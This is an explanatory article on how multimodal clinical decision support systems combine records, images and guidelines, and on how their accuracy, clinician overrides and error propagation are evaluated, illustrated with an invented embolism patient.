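# Multimodal clinical decision support systems: design, auditing and clinician override

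## What a multimodal decision support system is

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a patient-specific suggestion, warning or assessment during care. Examples include a dose warning on a hospital's ordering screen and a program that proposes a diagnosis from a CT scan and the doctor's notes. A drug handbook does not qualify, because its text is the same for every patient. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* adopts a slightly narrower definition from Wyatt and Spiegelhalter, which requires the software to use at least two items of patient data and produce advice for that case.

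A multimodal system uses several types of input, called modalities, such as laboratory values, clinical notes and CT images. Much of this material comes from the electronic health record, the hospital or clinic software that stores a patient's notes, results, orders and medication. The clinician makes the final decision and may accept, change or reject what the software proposes. Deciding not to follow the proposal is an override, whether or not the clinician records a reason. Whether a product legally counts as a medical device depends on its function and intended purpose, according to *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems for the Management of Noncommunicable Chronic Diseases*.

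### Rules, predictive models and language models

A rule-based system applies IF-THEN rules that people have written. For example, it might show a warning when a clinician orders dabigatran, an anticoagulant that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys, for a patient whose kidney function is below a set limit. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides such software into three parts: a base that holds the rules and the data, an inference engine that applies the rules to the patient's data, and a communication mechanism that shows the clinician the result, often on a screen in the electronic health record.

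Rules differ in how much information they use. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) distinguish basic systems, which raise an alert whenever the drug is on the patient's allergy list, from complex ones, which also use allergy test results and whether the patient has tolerated the drug before. Anyone can read a rule and see why it fired, but the rule uses only the data fields its author specified. Sutton and colleagues describe a vaccination reminder for patients without a spleen that depended on the record's problem list. Splenectomy was missing from that list for 71% of the patients whose records contained the word, so the reminder did not appear for them.

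Developers fit a predictive model to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing its rules by hand. For a new patient, the model returns a number, such as a 30% probability of a clot in the lung. Somebody must then choose the threshold above which the number triggers an alert. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that most such models serve a single clinical purpose. A clinician may also find it hard to learn why a patient received a particular score.

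A large language model learns from very large amounts of text and answers in text. *A roadmap for medical large language models* emphasizes that it can work with the free text of clinical notes, an advantage over earlier rule-based systems. The same model can summarize a record, list possible diagnoses and draft a treatment plan. It also makes its own kinds of errors. Baydili and colleagues warn that a fluent answer may omit a critical alternative, build on a false premise or sound more certain than is justified.

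A multimodal system can combine several parts. An image model scores the scan. In the fusion step, a model combines information from different modalities. Guideline retrieval finds relevant guideline passages and gives them to a language model before it answers. An agent is a model that chooses its next action, such as requesting a test result, over several steps. It may still be combined with ordinary rules, for instance to check the final dose.

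The first clinical decision support systems date from the early 1970s. *The iOSC3 System* lists among them AAPHelp, for acute abdominal pain, and two rule-based programs, INTERNIST-I for internal medicine and MYCIN for blood infections. Sutton and colleagues describe the systems of that decade as time-consuming, poorly connected to other software and often confined to universities. Decision support came into routine use largely through computerized order entry, which lets software check each prescription as a doctor enters it. *Clinical decision support system RHINA in the diagnosis and treatment of acute or chronic rhinosinusitis* recounts that this combination became known as a defence against medical error after the report *To Err is Human*. Language models entered the field in earnest only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

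### One suggestion, from input to action

Mrs. Lind, an invented patient, is 74, weighs 60 kg and comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, and orders a chest CT. If the scan confirms the clot, she will need an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps new clots from forming. Her poor kidney function complicates the choice of anticoagulant. Today's blood test gives an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) of 27, where a healthy value is 90 or more, and a creatinine clearance, another estimate of kidney function, of about 25 mL per minute. An eGFR of 28 from four months ago suggests the loss is chronic. Her record still contains an eGFR of 52 from two years ago.

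The guideline for her condition comes from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eight partner societies. Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, recommend the newer direct oral anticoagulants over older drugs such as warfarin for most patients who can take tablets. They give the same advice, at their highest strength, for patients with mild to moderate chronic kidney disease (an eGFR of 30 to 89). Below 30, they say it is uncertain whether apixaban, the direct anticoagulant that depends least on the kidneys, causes less major bleeding than warfarin-type drugs. The large trials excluded these patients, and the committee found no robust data on the other direct anticoagulants in this group. If Mrs. Lind starts on injections of low-molecular-weight heparin, her creatinine clearance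 makes it reasonable to monitor the drug's activity in her blood and adjust the dose. The recommendation is therefore firm if her eGFR is 52, but if it is 27, the choice is open and her doctor should discuss it with her.

The software first collects her notes, medication list and laboratory results from the electronic health record, along with the CT images. Suppose it picks up the old eGFR of 52. The language model then receives the wrong kidney function, retrieval returns the passage on moderate disease, and the screen shows a confidently worded suggestion that cites a real guideline. This is called error propagation, in which an error in one input, model or record carries into later outputs and decisions.

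Next, the models and rules run, and the system delivers the result to the clinician. The result may be in a panel that clinicians open when they choose, or it may appear as an alert, which is a suggestion or warning that the system shows without being asked. An alert is interruptive if the clinician must respond before continuing. A soft stop is an interruptive alert that the clinician can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order until a condition is met, such as the entry of a kidney test result from the past day.

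The software should store the doctor's response. An audit record consists of the stored inputs, versions, outputs and clinician responses from which an investigator can reconstruct the decision. Mrs. Lind's record would have to include the eGFR the model received. With a good enough record, the investigator can attempt a replay, which means running the decision again, unchanged or with one input altered, to see what determined the output. If replacing the old eGFR of 52 with 27 changes the suggestion, the old value was decisive.

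The clinician's action comes last, and it may differ from the recorded response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found that many emergency physicians in Seoul withdrew an order after an alert and later placed the same order. The log recorded these alerts as heeded, but Park and colleagues counted them as overrides if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

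### How often a suggestion is right

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Neither figure answers the question of a doctor who is looking at an alert, namely how likely the alert is to be correct. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place:

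Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An image model might detect embolisms with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each (the numbers are for illustration). Among 1,000 patients scanned because a doctor suspects an embolism, perhaps 200 have one. The model flags 180 of them and 80 of the 800 others, so its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 69%. If the hospital runs the same model on every chest CT, perhaps only 20 in 1,000 patients have an embolism. The model then flags 18 of them and 98 others, and its positive predictive value drops to 16%.

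Developers often report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC summarizes ranking across all possible thresholds, and a change in prevalence alone does not affect it, so it could be identical in the two settings above. It does not show how many false alerts a doctor will see at the threshold the hospital has chosen. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases. *On the alert*, which reports the conclusions of a European workshop on prescribing alerts, lists the best balance between the two as an open question.

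### Two opposite failures of review

Clinician review fails when the clinician rejects correct advice or accepts wrong advice. In Mrs. Lind's case, the software might correctly warn against dabigatran, and the doctor might dismiss the warning because the last twenty were irrelevant. Or the software might use the old eGFR, and the doctor might sign the order without looking at today's result.

Each failure has a well-known cause. Alert fatigue is a decline in response to alerts after repeated exposure, especially to irrelevant ones. Légat and colleagues add that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others, so repeated poor allergy warnings can weaken the response to a good kidney warning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. A remedy for one failure may worsen the other. If a hospital trains its doctors to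 distrust the software, they will probably reject some of its good advice as well.

A test of how well clinicians review advice therefore needs two scores. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them advice that was sometimes wrong and let them revise their answers. Relative AI reliance measures how often doctors who were wrong at first switched to the correct answer when the advice was right. The dermatologists did so in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Relative self-reliance measures how often doctors who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong, which they did in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. They resisted most bad advice but gained little from good advice, and their accuracy rose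 by an average of 1%. Other groups are more likely to accept bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, which used a small sample made up mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

### Why the override rate misleads

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the override rate alone doesn't measure how well doctors review alerts. For example, two hospitals might each have 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct. Doctors at the first hospital follow the 10 correct alerts and override the 90 wrong ones. Doctors at the second override all 10 correct alerts and 80 of the wrong ones, and follow the remaining 10 wrong alerts. Both hospitals report an override rate of 90%, although only doctors at the first followed any correct alerts.

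What matters is the number of appropriate overrides, those that independent reviewers judge to be clinically right. In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers, groups of physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert and then checked the overrides against charts and guidelines. Park and colleagues went further and judged both the alert and the response. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center:

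| | Physician followed the alert | Physician overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was clinically relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, but that rate does not show which overrides were appropriate. Reviewers found 340 of the 355 overrides appropriate, because only 28 of the alerts suited the patient. Physicians still overrode 15 of those 28 alerts, more than half.

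These counts are rough. Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, so the rate does not apply to the whole hospital. The reviewers also agreed only weakly on whether a response was appropriate (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and settled their differences by discussion. Even so, this kind of table separates the two failures of review, which is not possible with a log alone.

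### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can test a model on stored cases with known answers. These tests measure the software's accuracy and are easy to repeat with altered inputs. Baydili and colleagues caution that high accuracy in such tests does not establish that a model is useful in care, which also depends on the patients, the decision threshold and the consequences of each type of error. No clinician takes part, so the tests do not measure how clinicians review the model's output.

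In experiments with clinicians, the researchers know the right answer and decide when the advice will be wrong, so they can count both failures directly. But the participants know that no patient will come to harm, and they may have more or less time than on a ward. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together, which makes it hard to tell why the software helped or failed to help.

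Hospital logs record a large amount of real behaviour, but they usually include no judgment of whether the clinician or the system was right. Their categories can also be coarse. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race and Sex* coded each alert as 1 if the clinician took an action such as placing an order, and as 0 if the clinician acknowledged, deferred or dismissed it. An alert could therefore be coded as 0 even if a doctor read it, agreed with it and acted an hour later.

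Trials in live care compare patients whose clinicians have the system with patients whose clinicians do not. They offer the best evidence on whether care or outcomes change, but a trial that records only outcomes cannot show whether the model was poor or doctors ignored good advice. Incident reports can describe in detail how a failure happened, but they do not provide a failure rate, because uneventful cases are not reported and many failures go unnoticed. Surveys and interviews show what clinicians think of a system and why they say they override it, but their actions may not match their answers. In the pilot of mostly nurses, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

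## How records, images and guidelines become a suggestion

Patient data reach a multimodal system in different forms, such as a column of laboratory values, a typed note and several hundred CT slices. The software first converts each into a list of numbers, a step called encoding. It then combines the lists into a prediction, looks up what guidelines advise for such a patient and drafts a suggestion. Developers' choices at each step affect what the system can detect and how it fails.

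### Encoding each type of data

Laboratory values are already numbers, so the software mainly rescales them to keep tests reported in large numbers from dominating. A category with few values, such as sex, becomes a set of columns containing 0 or 1. Diagnoses and drugs have too many possible values for that. *Multi-Modal Fusion of Routine Care Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Ben-Miled, Shebesh and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives: grouping related codes, or using a model that assigns each code a short list of numbers. Developers who group codes must judge which ones are related. One standard drug classification sorts by therapeutic use and another by the organ on which the drug acts, so the same prescription can be grouped with different drugs depending on the classification.

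Designers must also decide whether the software passes on a single measurement, a dated series, or a summary such as the minimum, maximum and mean over a period. Summaries are easier to combine with other data, but they discard the order of events. Mrs. Lind's eGFR readings of 52, 28 and 27 have a mean of 36, a level at which the guideline firmly recommends a direct anticoagulant, but her kidney function is now below the range to which that advice applies.

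A language model splits clinical notes into words or fragments and represents each by numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Ben-Miled and colleagues point out that abbreviations such as BMI and A1C (a blood test for diabetes) are common in records but rare in general English. A model trained mostly on general text may therefore encode them poorly.

A CT scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. Each point has a value in Hounsfield units, which express how strongly the tissue weakens X-rays relative to water (Krones, Marikkar and colleagues, 2025, *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare*). An image model, usually a convolutional network or a vision transformer, reduces these values to a list of features. Developers often shrink images to a fixed size first, such as 224 by 224 pixels for an X-ray, which may blur small findings. For heart tracings and other waveforms,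 developers can use similar networks or choose the features by hand. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 intensive-care studies and found that hand-chosen features were the most common option for waveforms.

### Pixels or the radiologist's report

Developers may call a system multimodal whether it analyses the pixels of a scan or reads only the radiologist's report.

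A pixel-based system can run before a radiologist opens the scan, and it may catch a clot that the radiologist would miss. But it lacks the context in the rest of the patient's record. In *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology*, Tariq, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) describe a system at their institution that detects bleeding in the head. Several times a day, it alerts radiologists to blood in patients who have just had surgery, when some blood is normal.

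A report-based system starts from an expert's reading of the image, written as text, which language models handle well. But it has to wait for the report, and it cannot detect anything the radiologist left out. If the report on Mrs. Lind's CT omits a small clot, better text analysis will not reveal it.

Systems labelled "multimodal" differ in the kinds of data they use. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 46 of the 86 studies combined structured data with text alone, and only 28 used images. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) calls its eye-care system multimodal because the system processes guideline pages as pictures. It does not analyse scans or photographs of the patient's eyes. A hospital should therefore ask which files a system receives.

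### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion can happen at three points. In the formulas below, x₁ stands for the patient's encoded record and x₂ for the encoded scan.

Early fusion joins the inputs before a single model sees them:

prediction = f(x₁, x₂)

The model f might be a set of decision trees, and x₂ might be a list of features from an image model that the developers do not train further. Early fusion needs relatively little training data, and clinicians can often recognize the features. Krones and colleagues caution that one rich modality, usually the image, can influence the model disproportionately. Adding another modality later may mean retraining everything.

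Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own encoder, h₁ or h₂, and joins their outputs inside a larger network:

prediction = g(h₁(x₁), h₂(x₂))

Training uses the prediction error to adjust g and at least one of the encoders, so the image encoder can learn to extract whatever is most useful in combination with the record. Yang and colleagues found this approach in 54 of the 86 studies, early fusion in 14, late fusion in 9 and a mixture in 7; two did not specify. This approach can capture complex interactions between modalities, but it needs more data and is the hardest to explain.

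Late fusion trains a complete model for each modality and combines only their outputs, often as a weighted sum:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose a model that reads Mrs. Lind's record estimates the probability of an embolism at 0.40, and an image model estimates it at 0.80. With weights of 0.3 for the record model and 0.7 for the image model, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.68. With equal weights, it is 0.60. If the hospital's alert threshold is 0.65, an alert appears only with the first set of weights.

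A weighted sum is easy to inspect, but it cannot represent a finding whose meaning depends on another. Recent brain surgery should make blood on a head scan much less alarming but hardly change the reading of a clean scan. In a weighted sum, the surgery lowers the score by the same amount in both cases. An intermediate model can learn the difference if its training data contain enough such patients.

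Yang and colleagues list tolerance of missing data as a strength of late fusion, while Tariq and colleagues say that none of the three methods can handle a missing modality. Both positions are defensible. The late fusion formula needs every score, but each model works alone, so developers can drop the missing term and rescale the remaining weights. Without her CT, Mrs. Lind's score would then be 0.40. Developers have to build and test that fallback, but only 6 of the 86 studies addressed the absence of a whole modality.

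The names of the methods also vary. Ben-Miled and colleagues use "decision fusion" for a design that merges the encoded modalities just before one shared decision layer, which others would call intermediate fusion. Knowing where the inputs meet and which parts the developers trained together is more informative than knowing the name.

### Three ways to add guidelines

Once the system predicts that Mrs. Lind has a clot, it needs medical guidance in a form it can use to suggest how to treat her.

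One option is to write the guidance as executable rules. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule for neck injuries that checks for five findings: a neurological deficit, tenderness along the middle of the neck, reduced alertness, intoxication and a painful injury elsewhere. The rule recommends a scan if any of these is present and otherwise classes imaging as unnecessary. The same inputs always produce the same result. But people must translate each guideline into code, and much guideline text, such as "consider" or "discuss with the patient", does not translate well.

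Guideline retrieval avoids most of that work by giving the text itself to a language model. Chen and colleagues converted 305 eye-care guidelines into 7,001 page images, which preserved tables and flowcharts that text extraction tends to garble. Their system splits a question into up to three parts and determines whether each part needs a guideline. It rewrites each part that does as a search query and finds the pages whose encodings are closest to the query's. The language model GPT-5.2 then discards irrelevant pages. Another step passes the remaining pages to the model that writes the answer, which includes references to the pages used.

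The third approach uses a language model to connect the patient to a coded rule, which ordinary software then runs. Xiang and colleagues coded 15 rules for injured patients. Their system compares the encoded note with a description of each rule and selects those that match unusually well. A language model extracts the values the rule needs, the software checks whether the rule applies to the patient, and a short program calculates the result. *Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version for ordering scans. A language model assigns a one-sentence patient summary to one of 224 topics in the American College of Radiology's criteria, and a fixed lookup returns the scan recommended for that topic.

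Separating the two jobs let Yao and colleagues' method choose the right scan at least 40% more accurately than the same model did when asked for a scan directly. This held on each part of a set of 1,599 summaries. Some wrong topics still led to the right scan. For example, a patient with a major blunt injury whom the model filed under penetrating injury would still get the correct set of X-rays.

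Xiang and colleagues' system selected rules much more accurately on artificial notes than on real ones. On 400 artificial notes, it selected exactly the right rules 98% of the time, compared with 42% for a language model that received all the rules at once. On 144 real notes, the figures were 51% and 43%. The system also recommended imaging much less often than the plain model on the real notes, with a sensitivity of 68% against 94% and a specificity of 98% against 65%. This may be partly because the software treated any finding not mentioned in the note as negative. The reference answers were also weak, because the researchers had GPT-4o, the language model used in both systems, infer from each note whether the patient had received the scan.

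### When guidelines conflict, age or do not fit

The three approaches behave differently when the guidance itself is the problem:

| | Executable rules | Retrieved passages | Model selects a coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guidelines conflict | The output follows a priority that programmers set; without one, both rules fire | Both passages may reach the model, which may blend them or favour one without explanation | The system may run both rules and list both results |
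| A guideline is out of date | The old rule runs until someone rewrites it | The answer cites the old page until someone replaces it | The old code runs, even if the model chose the right topic |
| No guideline fits the patient | A rule fires anyway unless its code excludes such patients | The search returns the nearest passage unless a filter rejects it | The system can report that no rule applies, if its selection step allows that |

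A fixed priority settles conflicts predictably, though not always well. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care system that searches text for words such as "pus" or "necrotizing" and applies the highest matching risk level. This is cautious, but keyword matching alone cannot distinguish "pus" from "no pus".

In Chen and colleagues' system, the filter checks whether a page is relevant to the question, but relevance does not establish which of two contradictory pages is newer or more authoritative. The library mixes international guidelines with provincial ones and expert statements, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss recent updates and regional differences. If no page passes the filter, the language model answers from its own training, as happened for two of the three parts of the question in their worked example. A clinician who sees one guideline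 page beside the answer could easily assume that it supports all three parts, so the screen should mark which parts have a source.

Tests can also leave out patients whom no guideline fits. Yao and colleagues excluded such cases, so their accuracy figures do not cover these patients. Where several topics applied, they counted the most life-threatening one as correct. Xiang and colleagues kept the cases that no guideline fit, which made up about 37% of their real notes.

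### Agents that request findings and call tools

In the designs described so far, developers fix the sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes. The language model sends a request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then either sends another request or answers.

The review *Precision oncology* identifies only one study with direct evidence for an agent of this kind in cancer care. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that connects GPT-4 to several tools. One tool drafts a report from a CT or MRI scan when the case has none, and another outlines a tumour so that the agent can measure it. Other models predict genetic changes from microscope slides. The agent can also use a calculator, search the web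 and query a database of cancer mutations. It then retrieves passages from about 6,800 medical documents, including guidelines, and writes an answer with citations.

In one case, the agent outlined a tumour on two scans from different dates, passed both areas to the calculator and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. In another, it ran a slide model to confirm a suspected mutation and then looked up how to manage it.

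Ferber and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated patients with cancers of the digestive system, and four experts graded the output:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Answer paragraphs graded correct | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Answer paragraphs graded wrong but not harmful | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Answer paragraphs graded harmful | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
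| Expected statements that the answers contained | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

The paper's abstract describes the 91.0% as a share of cases, but the experts graded paragraphs, and a patient's plan contains about 12. One harmful paragraph can spoil an otherwise correct plan. Almost a quarter of the citations did not support the text, mostly because the source was irrelevant, so a citation gives the clinician somewhere to start checking but doesn't prove that the text is correct.

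GPT-4 without tools supplied only 30.3% of the expected statements. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the agent design, because the plain model could not measure a tumour or test a slide. A fairer comparison would give the plain model the same findings in writing. The choice of language model also mattered a great deal. With Llama-3 in place of GPT-4, 39.1% of the required tool calls succeeded, and with Mixtral only 7.8% did.

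*Agentic systems in computational pathology* judges that the test shows technical feasibility and not clinical effectiveness, which seems right for a test on 20 simulated patients. The same review describes a liver-cancer system that predicts seven tissue markers from MRI scans and combines them with passages from treatment guidelines. Experts rated its plans for 105 past cases. The system was 89% accurate at predicting whether the tumour had grown into small blood vessels, so for about one patient in nine it combined the guidelines with a wrong value for that marker.

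### Mrs. Lind's case in one complete design

Suppose a hospital has set its threshold at 0.50. When Mrs. Lind's CT arrives, the image model analyses the pixels and the record model processes her age, symptoms and vital signs. Late fusion combines their scores into the 0.68 from the earlier example. Because this is above the threshold, the software moves her scan to the top of the radiologist's list and shows both component scores. The radiologist confirms the clot.

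The agent now needs her kidney function. Searching the notes by similarity could return the old eGFR of 52, because a passage from two years ago may match the query as well as one from today. To avoid this, Quadri and colleagues sort the patient's structured records by date, insert the latest entry into the model's instructions, and tell the model to prioritize it. This safeguard is sensible, but they tested it only by checking that each component worked on representative queries. In this case, it returns today's eGFR of 27 and a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL.

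The agent passes the creatinine to a calculator. The Cockcroft-Gault formula for a woman gives a creatinine clearance of (140 − 74) × 60 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.9), or about 25 mL per minute. A coded rule compares this figure with the hospital's limit for dabigatran and removes that drug from the options.

Next, the system searches the embolism guideline for advice on anticoagulants when the eGFR is below 30 and finds two passages. The filter rejects the firm recommendation for mild to moderate kidney disease and keeps the statement that the advantage of apixaban is uncertain in patients like Mrs. Lind. The language model then drafts a suggestion stating that the scan shows a clot, dabigatran is unsuitable, and the guideline does not establish which of the remaining drugs is best. Beside the text, the screen shows the eGFR with its date, the result of the calculation and the guideline passage.

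The output rightly names no single drug, because a system that always had to make one recommendation would hide how open the choice is.

### Accuracy gains over single-modality models

Yang and colleagues found 73 studies that compared a multimodal model with single-modality ones. The multimodal model did better in 69, worse in one and had mixed results in three. In the 61 studies that reported an AUROC, the mean relative gain over the best single-modality model was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.7). That gain would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.835. They also cite earlier reviews that reported average gains of 6.4% across precision health and 7% for diabetes risk.

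These figures probably overstate the benefit. Researchers have little reason to publish a complicated model that performs worse than a simple one, and Yang and colleagues excluded preprints that no journal or conference had accepted. When a study tried several methods, Yang and colleagues used the best result. They also did not assess the studies for risk of bias, and the confidence interval does not account for any of these problems. Tariq and colleagues report that early and intermediate fusion models "often underperform" single-modality baselines because they overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of their training data. That is hard to reconcile with 69 wins in 73 comparisons unless many failures go unpublished.

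Weak baselines can inflate the gain as well. A team may spend months tuning its fusion model and only a day on the single-modality version. Comparing against the best single-modality model, as Yang and colleagues did, helps only if the original researchers built a good one. A fair comparison uses the same patients, similar tuning effort for each model and, ideally, a simple model of the structured record as one of the baselines.

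The gains may also shrink at other hospitals. Only 8 of the 86 studies tested their model on outside data, where the AUROC fell by 3.5% on average. This drop is similar in size to the 4.4% gain but does not cancel it, because a single-modality model would probably lose accuracy at a new hospital too. Tariq and colleagues' late-fusion model for predicting blood transfusions had an AUROC of 0.70 on patients from the hospital system that supplied its training data, but 0.44 on an outside dataset, no better than chance. In a separate check, a commercial-style triage tool for pulmonary embolism performed 10% worse in outpatients at their institution than in its regulatory testing.

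Even a real gain may not help a clinician make a decision. The intensive-care studies most often predicted death (44 of 86), followed by length of stay. Only four predicted the need for a specific intervention, such as dialysis.

### Accuracy gains from guideline retrieval

Chen and colleagues tested their retrieval system on 78 eye-related questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a model grades against criteria written by doctors. The system scored 0.552 out of 1 across all 78 questions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 scored 0.556 and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.586, so looking up guidelines brought no overall advantage.

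On the 16 hardest questions, the system scored 0.386, only slightly above GPT-5.4 (0.376) but further above GPT-5.2 (0.297). Its answers were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 (0.658 against 0.529) but less complete (0.048 against 0.114). This may be because the filter discards partly relevant pages, leaving answers that are correct but incomplete. Without reranking, the step that picks the most relevant of the retrieved pages, the system's accuracy on the hard questions fell to 0.446. GPT-5.2 reached 0.596 without any guidelines, which suggests that poorly chosen pages can make answers worse.

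Sixteen questions are too few to rank the systems. The paper also gives two accuracy scores for its own system on the full set, 0.627 and 0.619, which is a reason to give small differences little weight. At most, the test suggests retrieval may help with questions that depend on a precise threshold or contraindication.

### Tests with the image removed

A model given a scan and a question may answer from the question alone. If the note reads "sudden breathlessness, suspected embolism", "embolism" is a good guess even without the CT. Several research groups tested for this in 2025 and 2026 by repeating benchmark questions without the images.

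*PathoJev* (2026) reports such a test for two versions of a pathology model, and *SurgCheck* (2026) does so for questions about images of operations:

| Test | Model | Score with image (%) | Score without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA (*PathoJev*) | Smaller version | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| PathVQA (*PathoJev*) | Larger version | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| OmniMedVQA (*PathoJev*) | Smaller version | 75.3 | 39.8 |
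| MedXpertQA (*PathoJev*) | Smaller version | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Surgical actions (*SurgCheck*) | Fine-tuned LLaVA | 79.4 | 72.6 |

On PathVQA, the two versions score almost the same when given the image, but the larger one's score depends on the image far less, which the usual accuracy figure would not show. In the surgical test, small changes in wording, such as replacing the name of an instrument with "tool", also lowered scores substantially, although the images and correct answers stayed the same.

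Adding an image can correct some of a model's answers and make others wrong, which total accuracy can hide. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore sorts answers to 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing examinations into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong in both cases. The image's net effect is the share of answers right only with it minus the share right only without it. This was negative for some models, meaning the image made more answers wrong than it corrected.

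Other benchmarks depend more on the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which uses CT and MRI scans, accuracy without images fell close to chance. Without them, the small medical model MedGemma-4B almost always reported no pathology, so it did very well on normal scans and failed on abnormal ones. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that removing images lowered the accuracy of five general models by 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points. Two of them scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they tended to choose the same answer position. A low score without the image can reflect a guessing habit, so the size of the drop is only a rough measure of how much the model used the image.

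Swapping the image is a better test, because the model still receives a normal input. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then substituted an X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite. Four systems used the image to some degree but still kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. Another system answered yes whatever the image showed. A medical model that received only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the multimodal systems. But on questions that required the image, the best multimodal system beat the text-only model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

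*PSF-Med* (2026) found that the medical model MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image in 84–89% of cases. It also answered consistently when the researchers reworded a question, but this consistency may partly come from ignoring the scan rather than from reliability.

The patient's record should be tested in the same way. *IMCBench* (2026) removed the image and the record separately from simulated conversations with patients. Removing the record lowered the safety of the advice by an average of 0.23 points on a five-point scale, more than removing the image did. But the simulated patient could still describe the visible problem when the image was removed, so that test measured what the image added to a description.

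Most of these tests use examination-style questions and models that process text and images together. An image model that receives only pixels, as in Mrs. Lind's late-fusion design, cannot take the answer from the note, although a badly chosen weight could still make its output irrelevant. For any system that accepts both text and images, high accuracy does not show that it uses the scan. The developer should also report how well the system does on text alone and how often its answer changes correctly when the image changes. To test this with Mrs. Lind's case, the developer would keep her note, which mentions a suspected embolism, and substitute a CT without a clot. If the system still reports an embolism, its suggestion did not depend on her scan.

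## How errors pass from one component to the next

In a working system, each component's output becomes the next one's input, so a component that does well in its own test can still fail on the data it receives. Suppose a suggestion depends on three stages: reading the record, retrieving the right guideline passage and drafting advice from it. If each stage is right 95% of the time and the stages fail independently, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With six such stages, the figure is about 74%.

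This calculation assumes that any mistake spoils the suggestion and that no later stage corrects it. It also assumes that the stages' errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. If the three stages never failed on the same patient, their failures would add up to 15%, leaving 85% of suggestions correct. If they always failed on the same patients, 95% would be correct. Correlated errors therefore don't make the chain less accurate, but components that fail on the same patients cannot catch each other's mistakes.

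### One wrong creatinine, followed to the drug order

Mrs. Lind's creatinine is 1.9 mg/dL. Suppose someone puts her name on another patient's blood sample, and the laboratory reports 0.9.

The agent passes 0.9 to the calculator, which returns a creatinine clearance of about 52 mL per minute instead of 25. Her eGFR, which laboratory software calculates from the same creatinine, comes out at about 67 instead of 27. If the hospital's limit for dabigatran is a clearance of 30, the rule no longer removes the drug. The search returns the firm recommendation for patients with mild to moderate kidney disease. The language model drafts advice to start a direct oral anticoagulant and lists dabigatran among the options. Her doctor orders dabigatran. Her kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it builds up in her blood and raises her risk of bleeding.

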